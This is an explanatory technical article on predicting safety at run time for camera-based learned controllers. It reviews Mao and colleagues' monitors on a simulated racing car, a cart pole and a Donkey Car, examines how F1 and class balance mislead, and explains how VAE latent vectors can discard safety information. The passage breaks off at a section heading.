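# Predicting safety at run time for controllers that act on camera images

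## The problem of predicting safety from images alone

An image-based controller, also called an end-to-end controller, is a learned function that turns camera images directly into commands, such as a steering angle for a car or a sideways push on a cart. It is usually a neural network trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) or by copying demonstrations (imitation learning). An older design would first estimate the car's position and speed, then plan from those estimates. Skipping the estimation step saves a lot of engineering, but it also removes the few physical quantities that a safety monitor, a separate program that checks the system while it runs, would normally read.

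Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024), in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, ask what a monitor can predict from camera images alone. In their main example, the monitor uses recent images to estimate the probability that a racing car will still be on the track some steps later. They also want a bound on how far this estimate may lie from the true probability.

### The system, and what the monitor knows about it

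Time runs in discrete steps. At step $i$ the car has a state $x_i$, meaning the physical quantities that determine what happens next, such as position, heading and speed. The camera turns the state into an image, the controller turns the image into a command, and physics turns state and command into the next state:

$$y_i = o(x_i), \qquad u_i = h(y_i), \qquad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i).$$

A safety property $\varphi$ assigns 1 to every safe state and 0 to every unsafe one. For the racing car, $\varphi(x) = 1$ means the car is on the track.

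The monitor has the images and may have the commands, but it has no formula for $f$, which describes how the car moves, or $o$, which describes how a scene becomes pixels. Mao and colleagues treat both functions as unknown because they are often hard to construct and weren't needed to train the controller.

Whether a car is "on the track" depends on its true state, so someone has to consult that state, or a good substitute, before the monitor goes into service. The monitor's training data consist of recorded image sequences, each labeled with the value of $\varphi$ a fixed number of steps later. A simulator provides the car's true position, but for the small physical cars in a follow-up article, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025), people had to label more than 10,000 images. At run time, the monitor has neither the true state nor the labels. *Vision-Based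 Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) divides the information in the same way. Its recorded episodes pair images with states, while the deployed monitor receives only images.

Predicting safety from images alone can work only when the images contain some sign of danger, as they do when a car drifts off a track. The 2025 article gives an aircraft as a counterexample, since its structural integrity may depend on internal stresses in its components that cameras can't show.

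### Why the answer is a probability

A single image rarely determines the full state of a system, a problem called partial observability. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, explain this with the video game Pong. One screen shows where the ball is but not which way it is travelling, and a player needs the direction to place the paddle. The full state of such a game is stored in 128 bytes of console memory, which the player never sees.

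A short history of images can supply information that a single image lacks. Among 49 Atari games used in earlier research, Hausknecht and Stone could not identify any that remained partially observable given the last four screens. When they blanked each Pong screen with probability one half, the networks had to work out the ball's motion from a longer history, and the networks they compared used ten screens. So the length of history needed depends on how much each image leaves out.

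Mao and colleagues give the monitor a window of the last $m$ images, $\mathbf{y}_i = (y_{i-m+1}, \dots, y_i)$. The latest image shows whether the car is near the edge, and the earlier ones show its speed and direction. Past commands can also help predict safety. If the car is halfway through a bend and the controller has not yet changed the steering angle, the car is less likely to get round it.

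If one fixed controller drives the car and its output depends only on the current image, its commands add no information to the images, though they might still make learning easier. When a monitor has to work with several controllers, the commands add information because controllers can steer differently in response to the same images. The 2024 paper therefore distinguishes controller-specific monitors, which learn from one controller's runs, from controller-independent ones, which learn from images paired with commands.

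Even a good window leaves several states possible. Mao and colleagues represent this by a belief distribution $\mathcal{D}_{\mathbf{y}_i}$, which describes how likely each state is, given the window. It helps to write $F(x) = f(x, h(o(x)))$ for one full turn of the loop from camera to controller to car. If there is no noise, the present state settles the future state completely: $x_{i+k} = F^k(x_i)$, the result of $k$ turns. The probability of safety is then

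$$P(\varphi(x_{i+k}) = 1 \mid \mathbf{y}_i) = P_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathbf{y}_i}}\big(\varphi(F^k(x)) = 1\big),$$

which is the share of the belief that falls on states from which the loop leads somewhere safe. This is the safety chance, and $k$ is the horizon. Noise in the physics or the camera spreads the outcomes further, and the same probability absorbs it.

Suppose that in seven out of ten recorded moments that look like the present one, the car is running parallel to the edge, and in the other three it is sliding outwards. Only the cars in the first group are still on the track at step $k$. The chance of safety is then 0.7, even though each car's outcome is already determined. This number depends on the mix of recorded runs as well as on the car being monitored. If the mix changes, for example because a new controller makes the car slide more often, 0.7 becomes wrong for the same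 images.

The problem is to estimate the safety chance for a given horizon $k > 0$ from a window of images, when the system's $f$ and $o$ are unknown, and to give an upper bound on the estimate's error. The bound must hold in at least $1 - \alpha$ of cases for a given $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5, so $\alpha = 0.05$ requires it to hold in at least 95%. Conformal prediction provides this bound by ranking errors on held-out data.

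A monitor can also give a cruder answer. A label predictor outputs 1 or 0, safe or unsafe, where a chance predictor outputs a number between the two. In the example above, the label "safe" would be wrong three times in ten, and nothing in the output would reveal it. Labels go wrong in two ways, with very different costs. The missed-violation rate is the share of truly unsafe cases that the monitor predicts to be safe. The false alarm rate is the share of truly safe cases that it predicts to be unsafe. (The papers by Mao and colleagues count "safe" as the positive answer, so what they call a false positive is a missed violation, the dangerous kind.)

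The natural test for predicted chances of safety is calibration, which means that about seven in ten of the cases given a chance of about 0.7 should turn out safe. Calibration is a weak requirement on its own, because a monitor that always reports the overall share of safe cases would meet it and still be useless. But a monitor can be calibrated even when the images do not contain enough information to label every case correctly. This is consistent with both the 2024 and the 2025 experiments, in which Mao and colleagues found well-calibrated chances easier to predict than labels over long horizons.

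### Safe at step k, or safe all the way there

The introduction of the 2024 paper describes a car staying within the track "in the next 5 seconds", and the 2025 article describes one staying on track for the next $k$ frames. However, the formal definitions in both papers cover only safety at the single step $i+k$, written $\varphi(x_{i+k})$. A car that runs across the grass at step $i+20$ and is back on the asphalt at step $i+60$ counts as safe for $k = 60$.

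Control theorists have long distinguished safety at a single moment from safety throughout a period. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, use "reachable set" for the states from which a system can reach a target at exactly the end of the horizon, and "reachable tube" for those from which it can reach the target at any time within the horizon. They consider the tube more useful for safety. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety*, work with the corresponding probability, that of staying in the safe set throughout an interval, and warn that tiny risks at each moment can add up to a low chance of staying safe for long.

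The chance of staying safe throughout a run can be much lower than the chance of being safe at any one step. If a controller has a 0.99 chance of being safe at each of the next 100 steps, and violations at different steps are independent, its chance of staying safe throughout is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. Without independence, the single-step chances only show that it lies between 0 and 0.99. It is higher when the violations occur in the same few runs and lower when they are spread across different ones.

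Safety at step $k$ and safety at every step up to $k$ are equivalent if a violation is permanent, for instance because it ends the run. The definitions of Mao and colleagues don't guarantee that violations are permanent. In their second test system, a cart balancing a pole, a tilt of more than 6 degrees counts as unsafe, but the pole can tilt as far as 48 degrees, so it could become unsafe and then swing back. They tried a monitor that predicts the time until the next violation, which would have addressed safety at every step up to $k$, but it failed to train. The 2025 article lists the absence of temporal requirements among its limitations, so its results, like those of the 2024 paper, are best read as covering safety only at step $k$.

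Other monitors have different targets. Hoxha and colleagues propose one that can certify statements about the past, such as "always safe over the last *K* steps". *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) predicts whether a robot will complete its whole task. A good score on one of these targets does not imply a good score on another.

### Why methods built on the state do not carry over

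Engineers already have strong methods for showing that a controlled machine is safe. Nearly all of them start from $x$.

Reachability analysis, as Bansal and colleagues describe it, computes the states from which a disturbance could force the system into danger despite the best control. It needs the system's equation of motion, and the traditional solver works on a grid that covers the state space. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so five variables with 100 grid values each require ten billion points. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five dimensions and uses a neural network, DeepReach, to go beyond it. The images in the 2024 racing-car study have 4,096 pixels, each of which would be a state variable. The larger problem is that, even with unlimited computing power,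 the analysis would need an equation for how pixels change over time, and no such equation is known.

Control barrier functions have the same problem. In *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), the designer picks a function $b(x)$ that is zero or positive exactly on the safe set, and allows only commands that keep its rate of change above a limit. The limit tightens as $b$ gets closer to zero, so the system can approach the boundary but not cross it. Checking a command requires knowing the current $x$ and how the command changes it.

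Trajectory predictors learn the motion from data, without needing an equation, but they too take states as input. Trajectron++, a forecaster for road traffic by Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues (2020), typically uses the positions and velocities of cars and pedestrians, along with maps. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, add statistical guarantees to such forecasts, assuming that every state up to the present is known. In one of their examples, half of all runs meet the requirement, so an analysis made in advance can only give a probability of 0.5, whereas a forecast made after the first 100 steps of a particular run is much more definite. The image-based monitor is meant to provide the same gain without the states.

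Mao and colleagues describe two existing ways to include the camera in the analysis. Modelling the geometry of the light rays behind each pixel takes great effort for every new system, and approximating vision by something simple may be inaccurate. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) instead train a network to generate the camera image from the state and use it in place of the camera, so that a verifier can follow whole sets of states around the loop. Wide sets of states produce very wide sets of images, and the results quickly become imprecise. By splitting the sets carefully, they left 8.18% of the starting states of a cart pole undecided, against 21.88% when they simply halved every dimension. This is real progress, but it does not address prediction at run time. The analysis happens in advance, assumes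 that $f$ is known, and certifies the loop with the artificial camera. It identifies starting states from which the system is safe, which a monitor cannot use directly if it cannot tell which state the car is in.

### Working without the state

A latent vector, the short list of numbers into which a learned encoder compresses an image, usually takes the place of the state. In the 2025 article it has 32 entries. A world model combines such an encoder with a learned rule for how latent vectors change over time, so it can predict future latent vectors before the camera records the corresponding images. Like a single image, a single latent vector doesn't show speed. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which uses a world model to plan safe motion, therefore stacks the current vector with its differences from earlier ones and uses those differences in place of speed.

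A latent vector is not the physical state. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in a variable that safety depends on. An encoder trained to predict reward may therefore discard information that a safety monitor needs.

Monitors of this kind come in two basic designs. A direct predictor, which Mao and colleagues call monolithic, is a single network that maps the window of images to safety at step $i+k$. It does not represent the future scene, and it must be retrained for each new horizon. A forecasting predictor, which they call composite, first forecasts the image or latent vector at step $i+k$, then passes it to an evaluator, a classifier that labels the situation safe or unsafe. The 2024 and 2025 papers reach opposite conclusions about which design does better at long horizons.

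Both designs are exposed to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it was trained on. The 2025 article distinguishes two sources. The first is that the car may get into situations that were absent from the training runs, which can mislead either design. The second arises only with forecasting, because forecast images are distorted. An evaluator trained on real photographs therefore receives images unlike any in its training data, even on an ordinary lap.

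Neither design acts on the danger it predicts. Mao and colleagues treat the controller as fixed, and the 2024 paper places handing control to a human or switching to a fallback controller outside its scope. A safety chance of 0.2 therefore means only that the car will probably be off the track at step $k$ if the present controller keeps driving. The prediction does not cover whether hard braking could still save it. Once somebody brakes, the 0.2 no longer applies, because the loop is no longer the one that produced the training data.

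## The racing car, cart pole and Donkey Car tests

Mao and colleagues tested their monitors on three systems. Two, a racing car and a cart that balances a pole, are simulations from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard reinforcement learning tasks. Both appear in the 2024 paper and the 2025 article, which adds the Donkey Car, a small physical car that steers itself around a track using its camera.

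### The three systems

The simulated camera looks down on the racing car and follows it, so the car stays at a fixed place in the image while the track moves underneath. For the 2024 experiments, Mao and colleagues used grayscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, in which the track contrasts clearly with its surroundings. The car is safe as long as it is on the track. The monitor gets the last 15 images and predicts safety 10 to 200 steps ahead.

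The simulator doesn't normally report where the car is. Users have to edit it so that every step also returns the car's position and the shape of the road, as maozj6 explains in *hsai-predictor*, the code released with the 2024 paper. A program can then label each image without human help.

In the cart pole task, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright, and the images show both from the side. The pole is safe within 6 degrees of vertical. Here the monitor gets five images, and the 2024 horizons run from 3 to 27 steps.

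The Donkey Car drives on a two-lane track and is safe in the right lane but unsafe once it crosses the lane boundary, a mild substitute for an accident. TEA Lab, the authors' group at the University of Florida, shows neural networks driving cars from raw camera images, including some mishaps. The camera is mounted on the car and faces forward, so it doesn't provide the overview that the simulated racing camera does. The 2025 article reports horizons of 30, 60 and 90 steps for this car, and a 2026 study used the same platform to test the effect of faults.

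### Controllers, samples and labels

Deep Q-networks (DQNs) control the two simulated systems. A DQN is a neural network that estimates from the image how much long-term reward each available command will bring, and the controller issues the command with the highest estimate. In the 2024 paper, Mao and colleagues used three such controllers for each system, which let them compare monitors that learn from one controller with monitors that learn from several.

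The racing car data has 240,000 training samples and 60,000 samples in each of three other sets. For the cart pole, each of the four sets has 90,000 samples. The released instructions only partly match these figures. They give the same cart pole totals, with 30,000 samples per set for each of three controllers. For the racing car, however, maozj6 lists six controllers, each with 80,000 training samples and 20,000 in every other set. Six controllers would give twice the paper's totals, while three would match them exactly.

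The networks learn from the training set. The calibration set is for choosing settings and fitting the correction that turns raw network scores into probabilities. Conformal prediction derives its bound from errors on the validation set, and the published scores come from the test set. (Most machine learning papers use "validation set" to mean the data for choosing settings, which here is the calibration set.) The separation matters because networks usually make smaller errors on data they have learned from, so a bound based on those errors would be too optimistic.

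Mao and colleagues report that labeling the 10,000 or more Donkey Car images by hand took about 5 to 10 hours, including corrections, or roughly two to four seconds per image. One labeled image can be used for several prediction horizons, since it comes 30 steps after one window of images and 60 steps after another. The hand labels record what a person could see in the image, whereas the simulator's labels come from the true position. If an image hides something about the car's position, the label may be wrong in the same place as the monitor, and the test won't show the error.

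### Why simulators, and what they leave out

Mao and colleagues used simulators instead of large collections of real driving data, such as the Waymo Open Dataset, for two reasons. Training a safety monitor takes many examples of violations, and real driving data contain few. A simulator can also produce as many images as needed, each labeled with the true state.

These are good reasons, but simulated tests provide little evidence of how well a monitor would handle the visual variety of real roads. The racing simulator has no other traffic, no weather and no glare, and the track always stands out from the grass. The simulated violations also come from a few particular controllers, and a more reliable controller would fail less often and perhaps in different ways.

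The Donkey Car test answers part of this objection because its images come from a real camera and its motion from real physics, but it covers only one kind of vehicle on a marked track. The 2024 paper suggests training mostly on simulated or generated data and transferring the result to the physical system, so that fewer real violations need to be collected.

### How the papers score a monitor

Every label prediction has one of four outcomes. With "safe" as the positive answer, the standard abbreviations have these meanings:

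| | Monitor answers "safe" | Monitor answers "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Truly safe | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN): a false alarm |
| Truly unsafe | false positive (FP): a missed violation | true negative (TN) |

Precision is the share of "safe" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of truly safe cases that the monitor recognises as safe. The main score in both papers, F1, combines the two:

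$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

The missed-violation rate is $FP/(FP+TN)$. The false alarm rate is one minus recall.

The papers by Mao and colleagues use "false positive" differently from most work on anomaly detection. In anomaly detection, a positive usually means that something is wrong, so a false positive is a false alarm, and a false positive rate of 5% means that the detector flags one harmless case in twenty. In the papers by Mao and colleagues, the same rate means that the monitor misses one violation in twenty. Precision and recall change meaning too, since recall in anomaly detection is the share of anomalies caught.

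All these scores depend on the monitor's threshold for calling a case safe. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, label a case safe when its predicted chance of safety is at least 0.5. A higher threshold would miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms. They also use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well the predicted chances separate safe from unsafe cases across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen safe case gets a higher predicted chance of safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so halving every predicted chance would leave it unchanged. For this reason they also use expected calibration error, which measures how closely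 the predicted chances match how often cases are actually safe.

### What an F1 of 74% can hide

F1 does not count correct predictions of danger, because true negatives do not appear in its formula. A monitor that always predicts "safe" can therefore score rather well. If half of the test cases are safe, this monitor has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%, yet it misses every violation.

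Compare that with a real result from the 2025 article. On the racing car at a horizon of 180 steps, a direct predictor has an F1 of 73.83% and a missed-violation rate of 54.11%. If the test data are half safe, the two scores determine the recall $r$. With a missed-violation rate of $q$,

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{r+1+q}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{F_1(1+q)}{2-F_1} = \frac{0.7383 \times 1.5411}{1.2617} \approx 0.90.$$

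The monitor recognises about 90% of the safe cases and 46% of the unsafe ones, so its accuracy is about 68%.

| Monitor, on half-safe data | Precision | Recall | Missed violations | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "safe" | 50% | 100% | 100% | 66.7% | 50% |
| Direct predictor, racing car, 180 steps | 62.5% | 90.2% | 54.1% | 73.8% | 68.0% |
| Always answers "unsafe" | undefined | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

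The direct predictor's F1 is only seven points above that of a monitor with no information. Despite this small margin, it catches almost half of the violations, but it gives no warning of the rest.

Some monitors do always give the same answer in practice. In the longer version of the 2024 paper, Mao and colleagues report cart pole results for a pipeline that forecasts whole images. At three steps ahead, it misses 100% of violations and has an F1 of 64% or 67%, depending on the evaluator. From six steps onward, its missed-violation rate is zero, which would look perfect on its own, but its F1 is also zero, as both would be if it always answered "unsafe".

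### The balance between safe and unsafe cases

In the 2024 paper, Mao and colleagues note that the share of safe cases falls as the horizon grows. This would be expected if runs begin safely, because a label 200 steps ahead can never come from the first 200 steps of a run. The researchers resample cases with replacement until safe and unsafe ones are equally common, in both the training and the test data. The 2025 article mentions this step for the training data only.

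If 95% of training cases are safe, a network can get a low average error by nearly always answering "safe". Rebalancing the data to equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases prevents this, but the network's raw scores then reflect the balanced mix instead of the natural one. For an image that is equally common among safe and unsafe cases, an ideal network trained on balanced data would output 0.5. Where nine cases in ten are safe, the true chance for that image is 0.9. The scores therefore need correcting on data with the natural mix before they are treated as probabilities.

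The balance of safe and unsafe cases in the test data directly affects F1. A monitor that always predicts "safe" gets an F1 of 94.7% when 90% of cases are safe and 75% when 60% are. Without rebalancing, F1 can therefore fall as the horizon grows just because later moments are more often unsafe. The missed-violation rate and AUROC don't depend on the balance in this way, since they are calculated from safe and unsafe cases separately.

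The published scores suggest that Mao and colleagues did not rebalance the test data for the cart pole at 10 steps. For that test, the 2025 article gives one direct predictor an F1 of 99.65% and a missed-violation rate of 8.41%. If half the test cases were safe, a monitor with a missed-violation rate of $q$ could not have an F1 above $2/(2+q)$, even with perfect recall. That limit is 96% for this predictor. Both scores can be right only if at least 92% of the test cases were safe.

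The 2024 paper has the same problem, even though it describes rebalanced test data. For one forecasting pipeline on the racing car at 40 steps, Mao and colleagues report an average F1 of 86.6% and an average missed-violation rate of 76.5%. That combination would be impossible with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases. The researchers may not have rebalanced the data behind this result, or they may have computed the two scores on different data. Either way, comparing F1 scores between the two papers is risky, and the missed-violation rate deserves at least as much attention as F1.

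The direct predictor's accuracy of 68% therefore depends on the assumption that half the test cases were safe. If 70% were safe, the same two published scores would imply a recall of 72% and an accuracy of 64%.

In real driving, safe moments outnumber violations by far more than in any of these cases. If 100 of 10,000 moments led to a violation, and the direct predictor kept its 90% recall and 54% missed-violation rate from the half-safe example, it would catch about 46 violations and raise about 970 false alarms. Only one alarm in 22 would be real. Its F1 would still rise to about 95%, and a predictor that always answered "safe" would score 99.5%.

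### Whether the test cases are really new

According to both papers, each system's data was split randomly into the four sets. If the split was made frame by frame, many test cases would be near-copies of training cases. Consecutive racing windows share 14 of their 15 images, and the safety label rarely changes from one step to the next. With 240,000 of the 420,000 samples used for training, there would be an 82% chance that at least one of a test window's two immediate neighbours was in the training set. A network could then do well on the test by memorising those neighbours, which would not help it on a new lap.

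The released code suggests a safer procedure. The instructions from maozj6 include a command that runs one controller for a given number of samples and saves the result in a folder for one set, such as training. If every set was generated this way, frames from a single run would not end up in different sets. Each set would also need a different random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's random choices, because reusing a seed for the same controller could reproduce the same runs exactly. The instructions show one example command for the racing car and one for the cart pole, both with seed 0.

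In a revised version of the 2025 article, Mao and colleagues go further and describe each data point as coming from its own independent trajectory, a condition they need for the conformal error bound. Taken literally, this would require 420,000 separate runs for the racing data, each at least 195 steps long to cover a window of 15 images and a horizon of 180. The instructions give the number of samples, not runs, and don't limit each run to one sample. The three descriptions are hard to reconcile. Publishing which run each sample came from would be the simplest remedy.

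Each controller contributes to all four sets, so the test measures how well a monitor does on further runs by controllers included in its training data. Even with a clean split, the test would not show how well a monitor trained on several controllers does on a new one.

For the Donkey Car, how the images are split into training and test sets probably matters most. Neighbouring frames look very similar, so ten thousand images from a moving car represent far fewer independent situations. Keeping each lap's images in one set would give a fairer test, though it would leave fewer distinct cases to learn from.

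## Compressing images into latent vectors, and what is lost

Forecasting predictors usually work on latent vectors, because 32 numbers are much easier to forecast than 4,096 pixels. But whatever the encoder leaves out of those numbers is lost to every network that takes them as input.

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) compressed each frame of the same racing game into 32 numbers, and Mao and colleagues adopted its design. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of a car that acted at random, trained an encoder on the frames, and then trained a second network to predict how the latent vectors change. Neither network had access to the game's score. A very small controller that read only the current latent vector averaged 632 points and missed the track on sharp corners. When it could also read the second network's memory of earlier frames, it averaged 906, enough to count as solving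 the game. So the 32 numbers held most of what a driver needs from one frame, and the memory of earlier frames added information about motion.

### From image to 32 numbers and back

The encoder is half of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that learn together to compress an image and rebuild it. The steps below show how an image passes through the VAE used by Mao and colleagues. The layers are described in the longer version of their 2024 paper, and the sampling step is common to all VAEs.

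1. The encoder receives a grayscale image $y$ of 64 by 64 pixels. Four convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns, each halve its height and width, while the number of pattern maps grows from 32 to 256.
2. Two further layers turn the result into 32 means $\mu_j$ and 32 spreads $\sigma_j$.
3. The latent vector $z$ comes from adding random noise to the means: $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \varepsilon_j$, where each $\varepsilon_j$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution.
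4. The decoder $d$ runs through similar layers in reverse and produces a rebuilt image $\hat y = d(z)$ of the original size.

The noise gives the decoder slightly different vectors for the same image during training, so it has to learn to turn neighbouring vectors into similar images. This helps with forecasting, because predicted vectors are always slightly off. After training, users can drop the noise and use the means as the latent vector.

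### What each part of the loss rewards

Training adjusts both networks to reduce a single number, the loss. In the 2024 paper it has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{recon}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{safety}}, \qquad \lambda_1 = 1,\ \lambda_2 = 4096.$$

The reconstruction loss $L_{\text{recon}}$ is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, with every pixel weighted equally. It is low when the decoder can redraw the picture accurately from the latent vector.

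The second part is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In its standard form it compares the encoder's output with a standard normal distribution:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \tfrac12 \sum_{j=1}^{32} \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \ln \sigma_j^2 - 1\right).$$

The KL term is zero when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1, which makes the vector pure noise with no information about the image. Storing any information raises the term. It therefore favors compact, smoothly arranged vectors and works against the reconstruction loss, so the encoder keeps a detail only if doing so reduces the pixel error by more than it raises the KL term.

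The safety loss is the only part that uses the safety label. An evaluator $v$ looks at the rebuilt image and gives a probability that the situation is safe, which the loss compares with the true label $\varphi$ of the original:

$$L_{\text{safety}} = -\varphi \ln v(\hat y) - (1-\varphi)\ln\big(1 - v(\hat y)\big).$$

This term rewards vectors that the decoder can turn into an image the evaluator still judges correctly. Mao and colleagues set its weight to 4,096, the number of pixels in an image.

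This weight makes the safety loss count heavily in training. The longer version of the paper gives the racing car's reconstruction loss as 14.77. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an average over pixels could not exceed 1, so this is presumably a sum over the whole image, equivalent to a typical error of 6% of the brightness range per pixel. If the evaluator gives a rebuilt safe image a 0.9 probability of being safe, the weighted safety loss is $4096 \times 0.105 \approx 432$, about 29 times the reconstruction loss.

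Yet the safety loss made almost no difference in the one comparison that Mao and colleagues report:

| System | Training | Reconstruction loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | with safety loss | 14.769 | 96.743% |
| Racing car | without | 14.770 | 96.822% |
| Cart pole | with safety loss | 3.983 | 97.225% |
| Cart pole | without | 3.977 | 97.605% |

The accuracy column appears to show how often the evaluator judges rebuilt images correctly. Accuracy is slightly lower with the safety loss in both systems. The most likely explanation is that the safety loss had little to improve. The track is a large area that contrasts strongly with the grass, and the pole is one of the few objects in its picture, so a network that minimises pixel error has to reproduce both anyway. The 2024 paper credits its "safety-informed" VAE with helping latent predictors beat image-based ones, but this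 comparison gives no evidence that the safety loss was responsible.

Compression reduces the evaluator's accuracy somewhat. Its error rate is about 0.25% on what appear to be original racing images and about 3.2% on rebuilt ones.

These figures also suggest that the latent vectors kept most of the safety information in images the camera had already recorded. Mao and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the vectors had "failed to preserve sufficient safety information", because evaluators reading them directly did very poorly. But a rebuilt image contains only what its latent vector determines, so the decoder followed by the image evaluator is itself a classifier of latent vectors. If the accuracy column means what it seems to, this classifier is right about 97% of the time. The information was mostly there, and the latent evaluators failed to extract it. The better latent evaluators of the 2025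 article fit this reading.

It is unclear whether Mao and colleagues used the safety loss to train their 2025 encoders. They write the loss as $L_{\text{recon}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{latent}}$, with no safety term, but their training details include a safety loss with $\lambda_2 = 4096$. Judging by the earlier comparison, using the safety loss would hardly change the results.

### A codebook in place of free numbers

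The 2025 article also uses a vector-quantised VAE, or VQ-VAE. Its encoder produces several short vectors for each image, and the network replaces each one with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of vectors. The decoder receives only these entries, so an image can be represented as a sequence of entry numbers. With 16 vectors per image and 512 codebook entries, for example, the sequence would take up 144 bits.

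Replacing the encoder's output with the nearest codebook entry is a discrete step, so no gradient passes through it to train the encoder. The usual solution is to copy the decoder's gradient directly to the encoder, as if the output had not been replaced. Extra loss terms pull the codebook entries and the encoder's outputs towards each other, so that the replacement changes little.

A codebook could help forecasting, because rounding a slightly wrong forecast to the nearest entry can correct it before the error grows. The results depend on the system. On the racing car at 60 steps, Mao and colleagues report an F1 of 94.55% for a Transformer forecaster with a VQ-VAE, against 83.83% with an ordinary VAE. The missed-violation rate was similar, at 18.18% with the VQ-VAE and 17.13% with the ordinary VAE, so the gain came from recognising more safe cases. On the cart pole at 20 steps, the codebook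 lowered both the missed-violation rate, from 30.91% to 24.94%, and F1, from 98.93% to 93.83%.

### Why small hazards disappear

Both kinds of autoencoder can leave out a hazard that takes up little of the picture with almost no increase in training loss. Suppose an obstacle covers nine pixels and differs from its background by half the brightness range. Leaving it out adds $9 \times 0.5^2 = 2.25$ to the summed squared error, compared with a total of 14.77 for an average racing image. If only one image in a hundred contains such an obstacle, the average loss rises by about 0.02.

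Misplacing a track edge adds just as little to the reconstruction error, even though a shift of one pixel may change whether the car appears to be on the asphalt. If the decoder draws the edge one pixel off along a 20-pixel stretch with a contrast of 0.3, the error grows by only 1.8.

Ha and Schmidhuber saw a loss of this kind in a second game, based on *Doom*, in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. Their VAE, which this time encoded each image as 64 numbers, did not reliably reproduce the number of monsters. An agent trained entirely inside the resulting world model still survived for about 1,100 steps in the real game, where 750 counts as success, so a lossy latent vector can be good enough for acting well on average. Monitoring is harder because the monitor has to detect the particular monster that is about to throw a fireball.

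Some newer world models have no decoder and train the encoder to make its own next latent vector predictable. This removes the emphasis on pixels but can lose even more safety information. For example, if a ball rolls through a maze that contains a block, a model whose latent vector records the ball but omits the block predicts the next vector correctly at nearly every step. It fails only at collisions, which are rare but are what a monitor needs to foresee. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, cite a result that such training can reach its minimum loss while the encoder discards every unstable mode of the system, meaning every direction in which a small deviation grows, as a pole's tilt does when it falls.

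### Safe and unsafe states with the same vector

Mootz and colleagues give the problem an exact form. With $e$ for the encoder and $o$ for the camera, as before, the latent vector of a state is $\Phi(x) = e(o(x))$. The fiber of a latent vector $z$ is the set of all states that produce it:

$$\Phi^{-1}(z) = \{x : \Phi(x) = z\}.$$

A fiber is contaminated for an action $u$ if $u$ leads to a safe outcome from one state in the fiber and an unsafe outcome from another. Any classifier that reads only $z$ and $u$ receives the same input for both states and must give the same answer, so it is wrong about at least one of them, however much it is trained.

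Mootz and colleagues developed the idea for latent safety filters, which check a proposed action and can replace it with a backup. The idea also applies to a monitor for a fixed controller if "outcome" means safety at step $k$. When a safe state and an unsafe one share a latent vector, a monitor that outputs a probability of safety can stay calibrated by giving both the same intermediate value, but it can't warn about the unsafe state without also warning about the safe one.

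A fiber, the set of states that share a latent vector, can become contaminated in two ways. If two states produce the same image, every encoder gives them the same vector, so only another sensor or a longer history can separate them. If they produce different images but the encoder still gives them the same vector, the images contained the information needed to separate them, and a different encoder could keep it.

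### Counting the damage

A contaminated fiber is hard to find in recorded data because latent vectors are lists of continuous numbers, and two recorded moments almost never share exactly the same one. Mootz and colleagues therefore group recorded moments with similar vectors and similar actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe transitions (recorded actions with safe outcomes) that lie in a cell with at least one hazard (an action with an unsafe outcome).

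The overlap is also a lower bound. Suppose cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards, and a filter makes one decision per cell. To accept no recorded hazard, it must refuse every cell with $b_j \ge 1$, and with it all the safe transitions there. The share of safe transitions it refuses is therefore at least

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j},$$

which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches the bound, so no higher bound is possible.

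For instance, suppose one cell has 50 safe transitions and no hazards, a second has 30 safe transitions and one hazard, and a third has 20 safe transitions and ten hazards. The overlap is $(30+20)/100 = 0.5$. The measure is strict because a single hazard is enough to count all of a cell's safe transitions, so the second cell adds more to the overlap than the third.

### Three encoders in a maze

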